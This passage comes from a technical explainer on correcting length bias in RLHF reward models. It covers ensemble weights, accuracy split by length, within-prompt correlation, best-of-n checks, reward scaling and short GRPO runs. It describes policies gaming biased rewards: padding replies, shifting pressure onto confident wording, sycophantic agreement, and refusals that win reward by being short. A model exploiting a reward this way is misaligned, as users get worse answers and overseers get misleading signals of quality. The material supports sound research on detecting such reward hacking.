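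LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For instance, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the gain in quality is then attributed to the length term. The same error occurs in a reward model, but on a leaderboard it only misplaces a chatbot by a few ranks.

Both corrections are still in use. Lamparth and colleagues reported length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in 2026. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, includes additional features in its Bradley-Terry ratings to control for style, according to its *FAQ*. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends these features to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

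Arena keeps changing the set of terms. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena returned the search leaderboard to the plain regression by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms for two newly observed biases, one towards the reply shown on the left and one towards chatbots from the same organisation as those in the earlier turns of the conversation.

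### What to do with the length score

A developer with a trained ensemble can discard the length score, keep part of it, restore it on some prompts, or score every reply as if it had a reference length.

If the bias-only model in an additive ensemble depends only on length, evaluating it at a reference length adds the same constant to the score of every reply to a prompt. The best policy is therefore the same as if the model were dropped, even if the reference is 200 tokens for one prompt and 600 for another. Dubois and colleagues suggest trying their correction in RLHF, where the choice of reference would also be irrelevant if the length term were purely additive. The choice matters only when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to keep every reply that scores above a fixed threshold.

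Keeping part of the length score changes the reward. With a weight c on that score, the length effect in the earlier example is −0.27 + 0.77c.

| Weight c | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | q − 0.27 × l |
| 0.35 | q |
| 0.61 | q + 0.2 × l |
| 1 | q + 0.5 × l, as in an ordinary reward model |

A weight of 0.35 restores the quality that the length-only model absorbed, and a weight of 0.61 also restores the readers' preference for detail. Trying several weights takes little compute because neither model needs retraining. But the right weight depends on the correlation between quality and length. In the earlier table, the weight that leaves only quality ranges from −0.19 at a correlation of 0 to 0.54 at a correlation of 0.7, so a developer without a separate measure of quality can only guess which weight to use.

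Capping the length score limits the damage from a bad guess. If the score stops rising at 400 tokens and c is 0.61, extra length earns a small bonus up to 400 tokens and a penalty of 0.27 per standard deviation beyond that. The tanh in length-controlled AlpacaEval limits its length term similarly. A cap is easy to apply to a word counter but harder to apply when the bias-only model is a small language model, since the policy may find other weaknesses in that model's score.

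Restoring the bias-only score with a weight that depends on the prompt suits a product whose users want essays in response to some prompts and one-line answers to others. Computing the weight from the prompt alone is a sensible safeguard, because the policy cannot raise the weight by changing its reply. But ALBM learns the weight, g, from the same labels that contain the bias, so if annotators reward padding in essays, g will be high for essays. A sufficiently flexible ALBM model trained only on its combined loss would end up as an ordinary reward model, so any debiasing has to come from the extra losses and penalties. Setting the weight from other evidence, such as explicit requests for a detailed or brief answer, would avoid relying on the biased labels.

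Discarding the bias-only model's score remains the sensible default when that model only counts words, particularly if the starting policy already writes replies of a reasonable length. The policy then gets no explicit reward for length, and ODIN's comparisons at equal length are better evidence for this approach than anything yet published for the alternatives. Keeping some of the score is easier to justify when the bias-only model reads the text, because more of what it learned is likely to reflect quality. As with the learned mixin, a weight that depends on the prompt is worth using only if it works better than the best constant weight.

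## Checking the main model before and during policy training

Whether the developer drops the length score or keeps part of it, the reward can still favour length, penalise it or encourage some other habit. The checks below are in order of increasing effort: overall accuracy, accuracy split by which reply is longer, correlation between score and length, best-of-n selection, and a short policy run. Accuracy and correlation need only a fixed set of replies. Best-of-n and the policy run use replies that the policy writes, so they can reveal failures that a fixed set would miss.

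### Accuracy, overall and split by length

Overall accuracy is most useful for comparing three models on the same held-out pairs: the main model alone, the ensemble, and an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The ensemble should roughly match the ordinary model, and the main model alone should do somewhat worse because it lacks the length cue. If the main model does as well as the ensemble, the bias-only model has learned either nothing or much the same thing as the main model. If the main model's accuracy is close to 50%, the bias-only model has probably learned the quality signal.

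A reward model with high accuracy does not guarantee a good policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised policies against them. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and its policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy can therefore rule out a bad reward model, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two decent ones.

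Splitting the pairs by which reply is longer shows more, but it is easy to choose the wrong target. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which the annotators' log-odds are q + 0.5 × l and quality q has a correlation of 0.4 with length l. Annotators prefer the longer reply in 64% of these pairs.

| Reward | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, longer reply won | Accuracy, shorter reply won |
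|---|---|---|---|
| q + 0.5 × l (ordinary) | 71% | 86% | 45% |
| q (perfectly debiased) | 69% | 75% | 59% |
| q − 0.27 × l (penalises length) | 66% | 66% | 67% |

In this example, the reward with equal accuracy in both groups is overcorrected. A perfectly debiased reward is still more accurate when the longer reply won, because longer replies are better on average. Equal accuracy is the right target only on a test set that varies length or style independently of correctness, such as RM-Bench. On ordinary preference pairs, a moderate gap may be fine, but a gap as large as the one for ODIN's quality head (82% against 45%) suggests that much of the bias remains.

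### Correlation with length, across prompts and within them

A pooled correlation uses the replies to all prompts at once, as ODIN's penalty does within a batch. A within-prompt correlation is calculated separately for each prompt's replies and then averaged, so it better describes the incentive the policy faces.

In the example below, a developer fits a straight line to four scores and subtracts it. The slope is 0.44 points per 100 tokens.

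| Prompt | Tokens | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 100 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Factual question | 200 | 1.20 | 0.32 |
| Essay request | 300 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| Essay request | 400 | 2.20 | 0.44 |

Across all replies, the corrected scores have zero correlation with length. But the longer reply to each prompt now scores 0.24 points lower than the shorter one, and the within-prompt correlation has gone from 1 to −1. The original bonus was 0.2 points per 100 tokens, but the fitted line was steeper because replies to the essay request also scored higher for reasons unrelated to length.

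This can happen with a published correction. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a finished reward model without retraining it. It subtracts a locally weighted regression on length, as in the test by Shinoda and colleagues, fitted to the replies to all prompts together. The method assumes that the true difference in quality between two replies averages zero whatever their lengths. It takes 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 replies, and it raised RewardBench scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

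A word counter trained on preference pairs is less prone to this error because both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, and the counter learns only from the difference between them.

Zero is not always the right target for the within-prompt correlation either. In the q and l example, the correlation is 0.70 for the ordinary reward, 0.40 for the perfectly debiased one and 0.14 for the one that penalises length. For mathematics problems, the developer can get a clearer target by calculating the correlation among correct replies only. This holds correctness fixed, although longer correct solutions may still be easier to follow.

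### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, or whether the correction has lowered the policy's true quality. This holds for accuracy, correlation, calibration and any combination of them, even if the tester knows the true quality of every reply in the test set.

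The proof uses a reward that adds up three features of a reply: true quality and two unwanted features, which can stand for length and confidence here. The correction removes length from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues apply the same original and corrected rewards to four starting models, which differ only in how the three features are correlated in their own replies.

| Longer replies from the starting model tend to be | Policy's quality after the correction | Policy's confidence after the correction | Outcome |
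|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Rises | Unchanged | Bias removed |
| Worse and more confident | Rises | Changes | Improvement with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | Falls | Changes | Bias moved to another feature |
| Better | Falls | Unchanged | Overcorrection |

All four cases have the same rewards and test set, so they also have the same test scores. Adding categories to the test set does not help, because the missing information is about the starting model. (A change in confidence in either direction counts as a shift.)

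The proof requires the test set to differ from the starting model's output. If the test replies come from the starting model, the developer can weight each one by exp(score/β), rescale the weights within each prompt, and estimate what the best policy would write. The estimate is unreliable when that policy would often write replies that the starting model rarely produces. At β = 0.05, a score 0.2 points higher multiplies a reply's weight by 55, so a few replies can largely determine the estimate.

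Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell these outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the unwanted features in policies trained with and without the correction. In practice, the developer can measure only the features on their list and has to use a substitute for true quality, such as correctness or a judge's rating.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n sampling lets the developer check the main model on the policy's own replies without any training. The developer samples a set of replies to each prompt, for example 64, and selects the one the ordinary reward model scores highest and the one the main model scores highest. The developer then compares the selected replies for length, correctness and quality. The judge should be independent of both reward models, because a judge with the same bias would favor replies with the same mistakes.

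Lamparth and colleagues used this method to re-test two published corrections on five reward models. One was Huang and colleagues' calibration. The other, from Fein and colleagues, finds and removes the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates long replies from short ones. A small Llama model wrote the 64 candidates. The table covers 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and the win rates compare the replies picked by each corrected reward model with those picked by the uncorrected model.

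| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation: uncorrected / calibrated / direction removed | Length-controlled win rate: calibrated / direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 / 0.048 / 0.005 | 50.4% / 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama 8B | −0.061 / −0.099 / −0.011 | 48.7% / 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 / −0.065 / 0.087 | 50.1% / 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 / −0.138 / 0.032 | 48.2% / 51.7% |
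| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 / −0.228 / 0.041 | 51.2% / 51.8% |

Calibration reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and reply length from 0.316 to 0.037, but it left opposite length preferences on different sets of prompts. Within prompts, four of the five models' correlations ended up negative, which means those models preferred shorter replies. Three of the four had changed sign, and the Allen AI model's had been negative from the start. On grade-school mathematics problems, all five correlations ended up positive, which means the models preferred longer replies.

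Calibration had little effect on quality. It moved the win rates by less than two points in either direction, and average accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. The largest loss was 3.6 points, for the Allen AI model. These results don't cancel the gains Huang and colleagues reported, including better policies after DPO, but they show that the benefit depends on the reward model and the prompts, and that the pooled correlation does not predict it. The comparison between the two corrections is not independent, because Lamparth and Fein worked on both the re-test and the second method.

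If the main model's picks are worse than the ordinary reward model's, the developer can add back part of the bias-only score, trying several weights and selecting again with each. Lamparth and colleagues propose the same kind of sweep for partial corrections in general. If some intermediate weight beats the ordinary reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction has probably removed something useful, and weakening it will not help.

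Best-of-n can only choose among replies that the starting model already writes, whereas a trained policy can move well beyond them. It also depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot reveal a change in their scale.

### The scale of the reward

Removing a component usually changes the spread of the scores. The best policy depends on score/β, where β is the strength of the drift penalty, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. Halving the scores does not change accuracy, since the ranking is the same, but it keeps the policy closer to the starting model. A developer could then mistake a weaker reward for a less biased one.

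In the q and l example, score differences have a standard deviation of 1.28 under the ordinary reward and 0.93 under the main model's q − 0.27 × l. The ratio is 1.39, so relative to the spread of the scores, a β of 0.05 with the main model acts like 0.069 with the ordinary reward. The developer can correct for this by multiplying the main model's scores by 1.39 or by lowering β to 0.036. Removing a component can also increase the spread, if that component had been offsetting others.

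Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected reward to its original size on a fixed set of replies and reporting the size before and after. For policy training, measuring the spread among replies to the same prompt is better, because differences between prompts do not affect the best policy.

Rescaling makes the comparison fairer but does not identify the best β. In the example, it also raises the weight on quality from 1 to 1.39, so training pushes the policy harder toward quality. The developer can learn more by training policies on each reward at several values of β and comparing those that have drifted equally far from the starting model. Many PPO implementations also divide rewards by their spread in the current batch, which corrects most of the difference in scale. That spread changes as the policy changes, so the developer should log it.

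### A short policy run

The last check trains the same starting model twice, once on the ordinary reward and once on the main model's score, for perhaps a few hundred steps. The developer then compares both policies with the starting model on new prompts. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, together with correctness:

- **Length:** the average number of tokens, reported separately for prompts that need long and short answers.
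- **Confidence:** the probability the policy gives for its own answer being right, compared with how often it is right.
- **Sycophancy:** how often the policy abandons a correct answer when the user questions it.
- **Correctness:** accuracy on questions that require a written answer, not only on multiple-choice tests.

Their own experiment shows why length alone is not enough. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus a fixed penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. Each result is an average over four runs.

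| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

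The larger penalty shortened replies as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. MMLU accuracy barely changed, so a developer who tested only with multiple-choice questions would have missed these problems. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. The explanation is plausible, because hedging adds words and reward models penalize it. In tests by Fein and colleagues, starting a correct answer with an expression of uncertainty lowered reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. But the loss of accuracy is much better established than its cause. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and the experiment did not measure whether the reward came to depend more on confidence or whether the policy refused more questions. The 95% interval for the final TriviaQA accuracy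 is also wide, from 0.29 to 0.52.

The experiment used a length penalty rather than a bias-only model, so its results apply only partly here. A main model trained beside a word counter loses the length bonus but keeps any preference for confident wording, so the policy can still raise its reward through confident wording, as in the experiment. If the main model also penalises length, as q − 0.27 × l does, its reward has the same form as the one in the experiment. Accuracy clearly fell when the penalty pushed replies well below the starting model's 192 tokens. The smaller penalty kept length close to that figure, and the drop in accuracy was within the uncertainty. A main model that removes the length bonus without adding a penalty is therefore probably less risky than the headline result suggests. Training also capped replies at 256 tokens, which left little room for the unpenalised policy's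 replies to lengthen and may have hidden some of the benefit of correcting length.

Sycophancy is still worth checking for. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. A reward that favours short replies could therefore favour agreement too. Refusals are also worth counting, since a refusal is often the shortest acceptable reply.

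The developer should repeat the run with several seeds and, if possible, with a starting model from another family. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error in accuracy is only about 1.6 points, but differences between training runs can be much larger.

### How the survey classifies the published methods

In their survey of 30 published works, Lamparth and colleagues label ODIN, ALBM and the method of Shen and colleagues "not certified". All three improved the policy by some measure, but none of the papers tracked other unwanted features in the policy's replies. Their results could reflect a clean removal, an improvement with a side effect, or a harmful shift that the quality measure missed. Lamparth and colleagues give FiMi-RM the same label.

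The label means that evidence is missing, not that the method failed. The ALBM paper is also one of the five works with direct evidence of failure, but that evidence concerns only its balanced-data baseline. Length-regularised DPO is another of the five, because its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to 45% at one value of β.

The survey also reports that when Kim, Oh and Lee tried ODIN on a 3-billion-parameter model, the resulting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, against 19.0% for a policy trained on the ordinary reward. The starting model scored 17.0%, higher than ODIN's policy, so the reimplementation itself may have failed.

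### Symptoms, likely causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The main model alone is as accurate as the ensemble | The bias-only model learned nothing, or both models learned the same signal | Test the bias-only model by itself, then freeze it before training the main model |
| The main model's accuracy is close to 50% | The bias-only model absorbed the signal for quality | Use a word counter, or make the text-reading model smaller or noisier |
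| The policy's replies keep getting longer | The bias-only model underestimates the length effect, or a learned weight has collapsed to zero | Recalibrate the bias-only model, or fit and freeze the weight first |
| The policy writes shorter replies than the starting model, and quality falls | The bias-only model absorbed quality that goes with length | Add back part of the length score, or refit the length slope with a separate measure of quality |
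| The score favours length among short replies and penalises it among long ones | A straight line fits the length effect badly | Fit a curve and check calibration at several lengths |
| The pooled correlation is near zero but the within-prompt correlation is not | The correction mixed differences between prompts with differences between replies | Centre scores and lengths within each prompt before fitting the correction |
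| The policy barely moves from the starting model | The main model's scores have a smaller spread | Rescale the scores or lower β |
| Length looks right, but confidence rises and correctness falls | The policy is exploiting another feature, or the correction is too strong | Weaken the correction, add the feature to the bias-only model, or reward correctness directly |
| Results are good with one starting model and poor with another | Length goes with different features in each model's replies | Repeat best-of-n and the policy run for every starting model |
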